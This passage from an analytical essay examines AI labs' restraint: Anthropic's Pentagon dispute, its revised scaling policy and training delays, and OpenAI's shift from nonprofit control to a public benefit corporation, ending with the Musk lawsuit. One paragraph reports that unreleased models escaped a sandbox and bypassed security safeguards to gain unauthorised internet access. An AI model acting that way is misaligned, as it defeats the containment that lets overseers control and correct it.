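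OpenAI adopted a similar approach within about a week by offering a cybersecurity version of its own model to vetted defenders. If The Information's account is right, DeepSeek was instead alarmed enough by Mythos to take outside money and speed up. Holding back a model limits who can misuse it, but competitors can still learn from the announcement alone what is possible and how far behind they are.

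The voluntary phase was short. By June the US government had limited access to two Anthropic models, which *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) describes as a White House shutdown. It is therefore hard to know how long Anthropic would have held back by choice.

### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic had a defence contract worth up to $200 million, and the military used Claude on classified networks. The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of people in the United States or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. It argued that today's models are too unreliable for such weapons and that AI makes surveillance possible on a scale that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote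 existing laws.

In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products an adversary might use to spy on or sabotage American systems. The designation threatened much more than the contract, because defence contractors also had to stop using Claude in their military work.

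Anthropic brought cases in two courts, with mixed results. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that a federal district court largely sided with the company in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its First Amendment rights. In September a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation. By late October, Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

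In a court filing in March, Anthropic's finance chief warned that the government's actions could cut the company's 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. He was asking a judge for help, so he had reason to stress the danger. Revenue did not collapse, and it reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone, though Anthropic might have earned even more without the dispute. In its prospectus, Nolan notes, the company warned that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" whoever wins in court, and that customers might delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts.

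OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. It said the deal ruled out the same two uses, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, later admitted that the timing had looked opportunistic. Opponents of unilateral restraint predict that when one lab refuses, a rival takes the business, as happened here. But Anthropic's refusal also seems to have affected OpenAI's terms. OpenAI publicly endorsed similar limits and amended its contract after criticism, and hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position.

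Consumers also rewarded the refusal, making Claude the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store that weekend. Anthropic could hardly have counted on that when it refused, with a deadline approaching and the designation already threatened. Judged by what its leaders expected at the time, the choice was costly, whether it came from their convictions or from the company's structure.

### Dropping the promise to pause

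In the same week as the Pentagon's ultimatum, Anthropic withdrew its best-known promise of restraint. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each one required. Anthropic promised that if its models were about to become too capable for its existing safeguards, it would pause training or delay deployment until the safeguards were adequate, regardless of what anyone else did.

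The February 2026 version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the strictest safeguards moved to the industry recommendations. Anthropic now promises to delay development only if it believes it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. It added promises to publish a safety roadmap and regular reports on its models' risks, with outside review in some cases, and to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts.

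Anthropic gave several reasons for the new policy. It had found that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the lines it drew in 2023 were no longer clear. Governments had not introduced the rules it had hoped for. Some of the highest safeguards, such as security strong enough to stop a determined state from stealing a model, seemed beyond what one company could achieve alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense when competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic also argues in the policy that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

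That last argument is the loss-of-share term in the formula, and many lab employees accept a version of it. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. They think competition strongly discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone.

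But the same argument could have been made in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. An unconditional promise to pause is useful mainly when keeping it would hurt, and Anthropic withdrew it as that time approached. Under the old policy, competitors could also predict roughly when Anthropic would stop, so they could risk being a little more careful themselves. Now they have to guess how Anthropic's leaders will judge both the race and the danger.

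### The six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its makers intend, and to protect its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision and that the delay could grow if progress by January was too slow.

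He said Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as saying that the pause had already delayed some launches and that the company had limited its staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring.

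Under the other restraint, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment and a small first step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement or understanding.

*Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to safety and security work in recent months, and was moving more than 100 others, including several of the most senior. This may be a larger sacrifice than the delay, since experienced researchers are scarce and the first group moved indefinitely.

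Anthropic has given no figure for what any of this cost, but a rough upper estimate of the lost revenue is possible. Mowshowitz puts the company's third-quarter growth at 45%. If all that growth depended on new models, and the whole revenue curve shifted back by six weeks, each later quarter would bring in about 16% less than otherwise, or roughly $2.6 billion less for a quarter the size of the third. The true loss is probably much smaller, because existing models keep selling and research continues, unless customers leave for good. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* reported on buyers worried by both companies' earlier pledges to slow down.

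Investors did not seem to mind the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares, which had been on the stock market for 11 days, rose about 7% when trading opened after the announcement. Investors may have thought that the delay reduced the risk of a disaster or of harsh regulation. They may also have been reacting to rumours, spread over the weekend, that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

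Anthropic might have lost nothing by the delay. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining a set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Outsiders can't settle this without knowing Anthropic's schedule before the decision, which evaluators working inside the company could check.

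Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and shifted resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed testing environment. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) dates a delay to September, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. The two accounts may describe the same episode. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), Altman accepted that the shift to safety would have drawbacks but thought it worthwhile to maintain confidence in American companies.

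On the day of Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own, proposing shared safety standards and evolving limits on how intelligent AI systems may become. Anthropic's example probably didn't prompt this, since a frightening failure had already given OpenAI its own reason to slow down. Google looked less hesitant. Constantin notes that one day before the announcement, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

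### How much time the restraint buys

The AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate comes from a computer model of AI development in which AI systems do more and more of the research that produces their successors. Because the model's inputs are very uncertain, the forecasters consider a wide range of possibilities and report the median. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

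On those figures, every 15 to 20 days of delay yields only about one day of extra time. Lifland points out that Anthropic delayed one training run without stopping its research. Its staff and existing models can keep finding better methods, and the postponed run can start with those improvements, which presumably makes up for most of the delay.

In the same model, the 14-day wait has a larger effect, provided that Anthropic maintains it throughout the period of rapid progress. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures model to make their own estimates for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

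| Restraint | Milestone | Median or estimated delay | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
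| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

A wait can delay superintelligence by more than its own length because it is repeated for every new model. But Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is limited because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. They conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two that he said could greatly reduce the risk.

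Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14-day wait, he changed the 50 to 85. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from AI of critical capability, so the waits would total 84 days.

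These estimates measure only how long dangerous capabilities are postponed. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its models much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if those capabilities arrive on almost the same date. Lifland also sees value in practising a method of slowing down that governments might later require. All the figures depend on one group's model of a process that has never happened, so the ranking of the restraints is more reliable than the number of days.

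### The charge that Anthropic is not a safe company

Anthropic announced the delay when many of its former allies had turned against it. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company." The signers argued that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. According to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026), the organisers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. Signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, along with some people who want AI to develop faster. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

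More than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters the next day to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Nolan reports that a former employee who had resigned over safety spoke to them. Several prominent safety researchers had also broken with the company in the preceding months. Anthropic relies on its reputation to recruit people who care about safety, so too little restraint can also have a commercial cost.

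In his essay, Amodei answers this kind of criticism by arguing that Anthropic's record supports its strategy, because it has many times "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the mission. Mowshowitz thinks the record is more mixed: Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes constrained by circumstances in ways that are hard to see from outside. The cases above fit that description fairly well. The Pentagon refusal was costly and deliberate, the China rule was partly self-interested, and the change to the scaling policy went in the opposite direction.

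A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. If AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60% chance when a competitor does, the same odds as in the Redwing example, then stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely. The signers could reply that Anthropic's presence makes the whole field hurry. Mowshowitz similarly objects that a company racing to superintelligence to set a good example encourages others to race as well.

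### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic tells buyers about its duties as a public benefit corporation on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, so anyone who bought the shares knew that profit might sometimes come second. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic admits it does not fully maximise profits, but he thinks it plays down the sacrifices because it wants credit for a great mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible.

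He reads the prospectus as ruling out unilateral pacing measures beyond letting evaluators work inside the company. Anything further would have to apply to the whole industry. Yet five weeks after the filing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had, on its own, adopted a training delay, a pause in releases and a waiting period. The company's position may have changed in those weeks, or Anthropic may not regard restraints of this size as the kind of pacing that rivals need to join. The second explanation would fit the AI Futures Project's estimate of what the training delay achieves.

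It makes sense for a company to be cautious about such promises in a prospectus, because shareholders can sue over misleading statements. A company would take a legal risk if it advertised large sacrifices and didn't make them, or if it promised to put profit first and then made large sacrifices anyway. Vague language leaves it the most room to act either way.

The prospectus is much more specific about self-improvement. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. The 14-day wait therefore restricts the work that Anthropic says its future depends on. A longer wait would threaten that plan if it applied only to Anthropic, but the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require would also slow his competitors.

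## Nonprofit control of a company: OpenAI

How much Anthropic gives up for its mission depends largely on what its leaders decide at the time. OpenAI's founders tried to settle the question in advance by setting up a charity, which has no shareholders. Economists have explained why this legal form can make a promise of restraint believable, and their reasoning also shows why OpenAI's promise became harder to keep once it needed billions of dollars.

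### Why people trust nonprofits

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann gave the standard account in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). Some services are very hard for the person paying to check. A donor who pays to feed refugees abroad never sees whether the food arrived, and a family can't watch over a nursing home day and night. An owner who keeps whatever isn't spent has a reason to deliver less. Hansmann called this problem "contract failure." The nondistribution constraint removes much of the temptation, so donors and customers trust a nonprofit with money they would not give a company. The drawbacks are that a nonprofit has less incentive to keep costs down and can't raise capital by selling shares.

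The economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer modeled this as a founder's choice in *Not-for-Profit Entrepreneurs* (2001). They showed that even a selfish founder may want to give up the right to profits, because doing so weakens her incentive to cut quality after customers have paid.

In its first year, Redwing, the hypothetical lab, is wholly owned by one founder. Careful testing costs $10 million, and customers can't tell whether she has done it. Skipping the tests would trouble her conscience as much as losing $6 million, but as the owner she would keep the $10 million she saved, so she skips them. Customers expect this and pay $70 million instead of the $100 million they would pay for a tested product.

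If Redwing is a nonprofit, she can't take the surplus as profit. She can spend it on a nicer office or an easier workload, but suppose a dollar spent that way is worth only 50 cents to her. Skipping the tests is then worth $5 million to her, which is less than the $6 million value she places on a clear conscience. So she does the tests, and customers pay the full price.

| | Founder owns Redwing | Redwing is a nonprofit |
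| --- | --- | --- |
| Customers pay | $100m if they trusted her, but $70m in practice | $100m |
| Costs | $50m, without tests | $60m, with tests |
| Surplus | $20m | $40m |
| Value to the founder | $14m, after her conscience | $20m |

More generally, let d be what a dollar of surplus is worth to the founder, and let b be how much cutting a corner would bother her, measured in dollars. She cuts the corner only if it saves more than b/d. For an owner, d is 1, and for the founder of a nonprofit it is lower. Halving d doubles the saving needed to tempt her. But if b is zero, she cuts corners under either legal form, so nonprofit status can only strengthen scruples the founder already has.

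The argument weakens when a nonprofit owns a company that sells shares. The nondistribution constraint still binds the nonprofit, but the company can pay out profits to investors and staff. An executive with shares gains from skipping a test much as an owner would. Only the nonprofit's directors still have a weaker incentive to skip tests, so the safeguard depends on whether they can see what the company is doing and overrule it.

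Redwing's customers pay more if they believe the founder will be careful, but an outside investor may pay less, because the care could reduce the investor's returns. OpenAI told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to invest because of its nonprofit governance, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*. The general public has the most at stake in AI safety but mostly isn't paying for it, so it can't reward a careful lab with a higher price.

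The model also assumes that the founder can't change her mind. A nonprofit's original promise is worth much less if it can hand its company to investors once the company becomes valuable.

### From charity to company

In 2015, OpenAI's founders worried that Google, which had bought the AI lab DeepMind, would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) first and answer to its shareholders. They incorporated OpenAI as a Delaware nonprofit. They also wanted to compete for talent. In an email that year, Altman suggested that the technology could belong to the world through a nonprofit while the staff got "startup-like compensation if it works."

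OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document, set out a charitable purpose. The directors ran the lab and had a legal duty to pursue that purpose. If they betrayed it, the attorney general could take them to court. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity," according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

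Donors gave OpenAI $130.5 million, far less than its leaders had come to think they needed for computing power. In 2019 the leaders created a company controlled by the nonprofit and sold stakes in it. Altman later said they chose this structure because too little would happen if OpenAI were a nonprofit and too much if it were a for-profit.

The new structure extended the chain by one link, and OpenAI added several safeguards to keep the link from breaking. Not For Private Gain (2025), a coalition of legal experts, charities and former OpenAI employees, describes them in an open letter:

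- The nonprofit's board controlled the company directly, down to the level of management.
- Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the company's duty to OpenAI's Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake.
- Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.
- The nonprofit would receive all profits above a cap on investors' returns.
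- The nonprofit would govern any AGI, and Microsoft, the largest investor, would have no rights to it.

In the terms of Glaeser and Shleifer's model, OpenAI accepted that its staff and investors would have strong financial incentives, but tried to limit how much the directors who could overrule them stood to gain from profit. Altman told Congress in May 2023 that this structure kept OpenAI focused on its mission. Six months later the board used its power to dismiss him, but he returned within days.

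### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed ending its nonprofit's control of the company. The company would have become a public benefit corporation (PBC) that ran its own affairs. The nonprofit would have become a rich foundation with a minority stake in the PBC. It would have hired its own staff and pursued charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science.

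OpenAI argued that investors wanted a simpler structure and that it would need far more capital than any charity could raise. There is also a case that the plan could serve the mission. *Obsolete*, a newsletter critical of the restructuring, suggested that a truly independent nonprofit with $150 billion might do more good by lobbying for binding safeguards on every lab than by controlling one lab that others could overtake. In the formula for when restraint is worthwhile, this would be an attempt to raise h, the chance of a good outcome when a rival wins. OpenAI's plan for its nonprofit didn't include anything like this.

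In its April 2025 letter, Not For Private Gain replied that no sum of money could serve the mission as well as control of a leading AI company. Under the plan, the directors would no longer owe the public an enforceable duty. Only shareholders can sue a PBC's directors for striking the wrong balance between profit and public benefit, and they rarely sue when winning would reduce their returns. The coalition urged the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, to stop the plan.

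Luigi Zingales, one of the two economists behind the idea of amoral drift, doubted that OpenAI needed to end nonprofit control to raise money. He thought investors could accept the cap. He argued that the real purpose of the transfer was to override the mandate to use AI for humanity's benefit.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review in October 2024, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was conducting his own. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI changed course and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Jennings's office credits the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. OpenAI kept the rest of the plan, including converting to a PBC and removing the cap.

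The nonprofit's board had a duty to protect the mission, but it first agreed to give up its main means of doing so, and state officials then persuaded it not to. The episode is better evidence for the value of outside enforcement than for the board's reliability. It also suggests that the founders' 2015 commitment was more binding than a promise alone, because undoing it required the consent of officials whom OpenAI did not choose.

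### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the company became OpenAI Group PBC. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the result with what came before and with the abandoned plan. The main differences are these:

| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
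| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's power over the company | Direct control of management | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints directors, approves safety and security decisions |
| Who governs AGI? | The nonprofit | The company | The company, subject to those powers |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | Reportedly about 2%, plus profits above the cap | Reportedly 9–19% | 26%, plus a warrant |

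**Directors.** The Foundation alone can appoint the company's directors, a right it holds through a special class of stock, Class N. It can also remove directors, but Not For Private Gain found in the company's certificate of incorporation that a two-thirds vote of shareholders can too, as long as shareholders other than the Foundation don't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

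Other shareholders would find it hard to exploit this weakness in the Foundation's control. On the stakes held at closing, if the Foundation voted its 26% against a removal, they would need about 90% of the remaining shares to reach two-thirds, which is impossible without Microsoft's 27%. Even if they succeeded, the Foundation would choose the replacement. This protection will weaken as OpenAI sells new shares. With a 15% stake, the Foundation would lose if 78% of the other shares voted against it.

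The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell its main assets or, with some exceptions for acquisitions, create new shares that can vote for directors. The Foundation keeps these rights as long as it holds its Class N stock, but the California Attorney General's (2025) agreement with OpenAI lets the Foundation's own board decide whether to give up that stock.

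The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion at closing. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Fortune (2025) reported that, in a separate deal, Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until AGI is verified, whichever comes first. Microsoft gave up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud supplier, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. Microsoft's rights also no longer exclude AGI, so the nonprofit can no longer choose to build AGI and keep it off the market.

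The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee reviews how the whole organisation develops and releases models. It can order the company to reduce a risk or halt a release, even when the model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and must receive the same information as its directors.

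These powers are strong on paper, but some of the details aren't public. California's agreement refers to a September 2024 board resolution for the specifics of the committee's authority, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish that resolution. The coalition also doubts that part-time directors can oversee thousands of employees working at the frontier of a fast-moving technology unless the committee has full-time staff and its own experts.

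The company must give the Foundation reasonable access to its models, research and employees free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. This clause may turn out to be one of the more useful ones, because a nonprofit that depended on the company's goodwill for information would struggle to oversee it.

### Who can enforce the terms

Jennings issued a formal statement that she did not object to the restructuring, and Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. Both documents depend on largely the same conditions. Besides the terms on directors and safety, OpenAI agreed to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year and to keep a majority of the company's board independent. Senior executives must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available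 to meet it twice a year.

The Foundation must also give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission or a material cut in its own Class N rights. The office can hire experts to review the proposal and charge the Foundation for them. It cannot veto the proposal, so an attorney general who objected would have to go to court within about three weeks or try to undo the change afterwards. California's superior court in San Francisco hears disputes under the memorandum, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

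The attorneys general also keep their ordinary power over charities. They could sue the Foundation's directors for keeping company directors who undermine the mission, or for letting the company release a dangerous model for commercial reasons. Not For Private Gain argues that this arrangement could bring more oversight in practice than the 2019 structure did. The attorneys general had broader legal powers then, but no regular meetings or list of specific promises to check.

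Members of the public can't enforce any of this, so the protection depends on two elected officials who also care about jobs and tax revenue. OpenAI executives had told *The Wall Street Journal* that the company might leave California if it didn't get its way, though Altman later said he had promised Bonta not to threaten this. The memorandum opens with several paragraphs about OpenAI's value to the state's economy, and its first promise is to keep the headquarters in California. Such considerations will probably still matter when the state has to decide whether to sue.

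### Safety decisions and everything else

The most important rule in the new structure is that the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security issues. On all other issues, they balance the mission against profit, as the directors of any PBC do.

Within its scope, the rule is stricter than PBC law and simpler to apply. Suppose the company has finished a model that might help people build weapons, and three more months of work on its safeguards would cost $5 billion in sales. An ordinary PBC board could weigh the lost sales against the danger, but OpenAI's board must ignore them, except perhaps where the loss would itself affect safety.

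That exception could be large. A director who believes that OpenAI is more careful than its rivals can argue that losing ground to them is bad for humanity, and that safety is therefore a reason to release the model now. The rule keeps investors' returns out of the discussion, but it still lets directors consider the loss of share to rivals, which is the loss-of-share term in the formula.

The terms also don't fully settle what counts as a safety issue. They expressly cover the actions of the Safety and Security Committee and the company board's handling of the same issues. Not For Private Gain criticizes them for not explicitly covering lobbying, where a company might oppose a safety law because it would cost money. Decisions about how much capital to raise, how many chips to order and what growth to promise investors also look commercial, but a company that has committed to spending hundreds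 of billions of dollars will find it harder to delay a model later, whatever its directors are allowed to consider at that point.

In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safer project that is close to AGI. The attorneys general required OpenAI to publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out its mission, which a lawyer in Jennings's office called a key concession. This requirement may help explain why the Charter stayed on the website after Altman had published a newer set of principles. But Not For Private Gain points out that the promise isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would be legally binding.

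### Whether the control is real

Critics' main complaint is that the Foundation and the company have almost the same directors. At closing, everyone on the Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's. The Foundation's directors therefore appoint and oversee mostly themselves, which makes the Foundation a weak check on the company. Not For Private Gain warns that if the shared directors feel loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to hire and fire them means almost nothing. That power would then mainly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

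OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance" and make sure that the mission and commercial success advance together. This defense has some merit, because directors who sit on both boards know far more about the company than outsiders would, and information was one of the things a nonprofit parent was most likely to lack. Todor Markov, a former employee, told *Obsolete* that the overlap matters less because the Foundation's directors still owe a legal duty to the mission, which the attorneys general can enforce. But a separate overseer is meant to act when the mission and commercial success don't advance together, and OpenAI mostly assumes that they will.

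The attorneys general asked for only a small change. A second Foundation director had to leave the company's board within a year of the restructuring, by late October 2026, and directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties. OpenAI's undated structure page describes the move as still to come, so it is unclear whether the company met the deadline. The same page lists a newer Foundation director, Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's research on aligning language models. Not For Private Gain had asked for someone with relevant expertise, though it also wanted that person to be independent of the company's board.

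The directors' independence from OpenAI's business is another weak point. The company's board decides who counts as independent. *Obsolete* argued in October 2025 that four of the board's eight members plausibly didn't qualify: Altman, who is an employee, and three others whose businesses were customers of OpenAI or could gain from its growth. OpenAI counted those three as independent.

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen went further and called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Public Citizen argues in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that the combined organisation had been operating as a for-profit since at least November 2023. Altman's dismissal that month is a counterexample to Weissman's claim, but its quick reversal mostly supports him.

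The Foundation's wealth poses a different problem because it depends on the company's value. If a delayed release cut that value by $10 billion, the Foundation's 26% stake would fall by $2.6 billion, money it could have spent on curing diseases. Its directors can't keep that money for themselves, but they may still care about losing it. OpenAI presents this link as an advantage. In *Built to benefit everyone*, board chair Taylor (2025) wrote that the more the company succeeds, the more the Foundation will have for its philanthropy, starting with a $25 billion commitment to health and to making society more resilient to AI.

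Not For Private Gain seems to overstate how much the warrant worsens this by rewarding speed. According to OpenAI, the number of extra shares depends on the share price when the warrant expires after 15 years. The price must grow by almost 17% a year to rise tenfold by then, and a delay of a few months in 2027 would barely affect whether it does. The older structure also gave the nonprofit a reason to want enormous commercial success, since most of the money it hoped to receive would have come from profits above the cap. The main difference is that the new stake is already worth a great deal, so the Foundation loses value each time the price falls. It could reduce this exposure by selling ordinary shares without losing its right to appoint directors, which comes from the separate Class N stock.

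Some critics object more to what the nonprofit gave up for its stake than to the stake's size. Mowshowitz called the restructuring the greatest theft in human history. He argued that control alone should have entitled the nonprofit to 20–40% of the company, on top of any compensation for the lost profits above the cap.

Another complaint is that OpenAI changed the wording of its mission. Its tax filings used to describe its aim as AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." In February 2026 Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, pointed out in *The Conversation* that the filing for 2024 had dropped both "safely" and the phrase about financial return.

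The change matters less than it appears to, because a charity's binding purpose is in its certificate of incorporation. The purpose that Not For Private Gain quoted from OpenAI's articles in April 2025, "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity," already lacked the word. The attorneys general required the company to adopt the same mission, and Jennings's office describes it as including safe development. The other deletion is more revealing, because it would have been hard for OpenAI to keep telling the tax authorities that it felt no need to generate a financial return while it was preparing to give investors ordinary stock.

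### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued in federal court in California on 5 August 2024 to undo the arrangement. He mainly claimed breach of charitable trust, alleging that OpenAI had taken money given for a charitable purpose and used it for something else. He also claimed unjust enrichment, arguing that Altman and Brockman had profited from his gift at the charity's expense.

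Musk sought remedies that could have required OpenAI and Microsoft to give the nonprofit up to $150 billion, according to Michigan Public (2026). He also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company. In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to decide the main claims without a trial.

Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) sets out both sides' stories, each of them plausible. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the jury, "You can't steal a charity," and compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over the building and sells the Picassos. He also questioned Brockman about an old journal entry that called it "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out.

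Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had wanted control of OpenAI, had stopped donating when they refused, and had tried to merge it into his car company, Tesla. According to them, he sued only after OpenAI had succeeded and he had started a rival, xAI. Their lawyers also argued that there was no trust to enforce, because Musk had given the money without conditions.

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of trial and less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, so they did not decide any of this. He had three years to bring his claims, and the jury found that he knew about the conduct he complained of before 5 August 2021, exactly three years before he filed (Swift and Miller, 2026, *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial*).

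Musk had argued that the breach was not complete, or at least not visible to him, until 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion and, he claimed, made OpenAI remove the cap on profits. OpenAI replied that he had stopped donating directly in 2017 and that everyone knew about the for-profit company by 2019. The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. The finding on timing also ended Musk's claim that Microsoft had helped with the breach.

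Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. He called the verdict "a calendar technicality." OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said it was substantive because it showed that Musk had saved up his claims to use against a competitor. The judge suggested that an appeal could be difficult, Fortune (2026) reported. Appeals courts are reluctant to overturn a jury's findings of fact, including a finding about when Musk knew something.

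The jury did not find that Musk's stories were untrue or that OpenAI was a mission-driven nonprofit, although Savitt also told reporters that it had. No court has yet decided whether donations like Musk's created a charitable trust, or whether OpenAI violated one by turning itself into a company with investors.

The verdict reveals a problem with relying on donors to police a nonprofit. A time limit on lawsuits suits a single event such as a theft, but OpenAI changed over a decade, through a subsidiary, several investments by Microsoft and finally a restructuring. A donor who sues at the first step has little harm to show, and one who waits until the harm is obvious may find that the time limit began running years earlier. Because mission drift is gradual almost by definition, the attorneys general's standing agreement with OpenAI is a better tool than a donor's lawsuit, provided they use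 it.

### The postponed stock-market listing

The restructuring and the verdict removed two obstacles to selling OpenAI's shares to the public. On 8 June 2026 the company, then valued at $852 billion, announced that it had filed confidential paperwork for a listing. It had not decided when to go ahead, and explained that some of the things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*).

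In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026. He called it an "ill-advised moment to go public", citing the work that OpenAI, the rest of the industry and governments still had to do on safety and alignment (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) reported that the market was not the reason for the delay.

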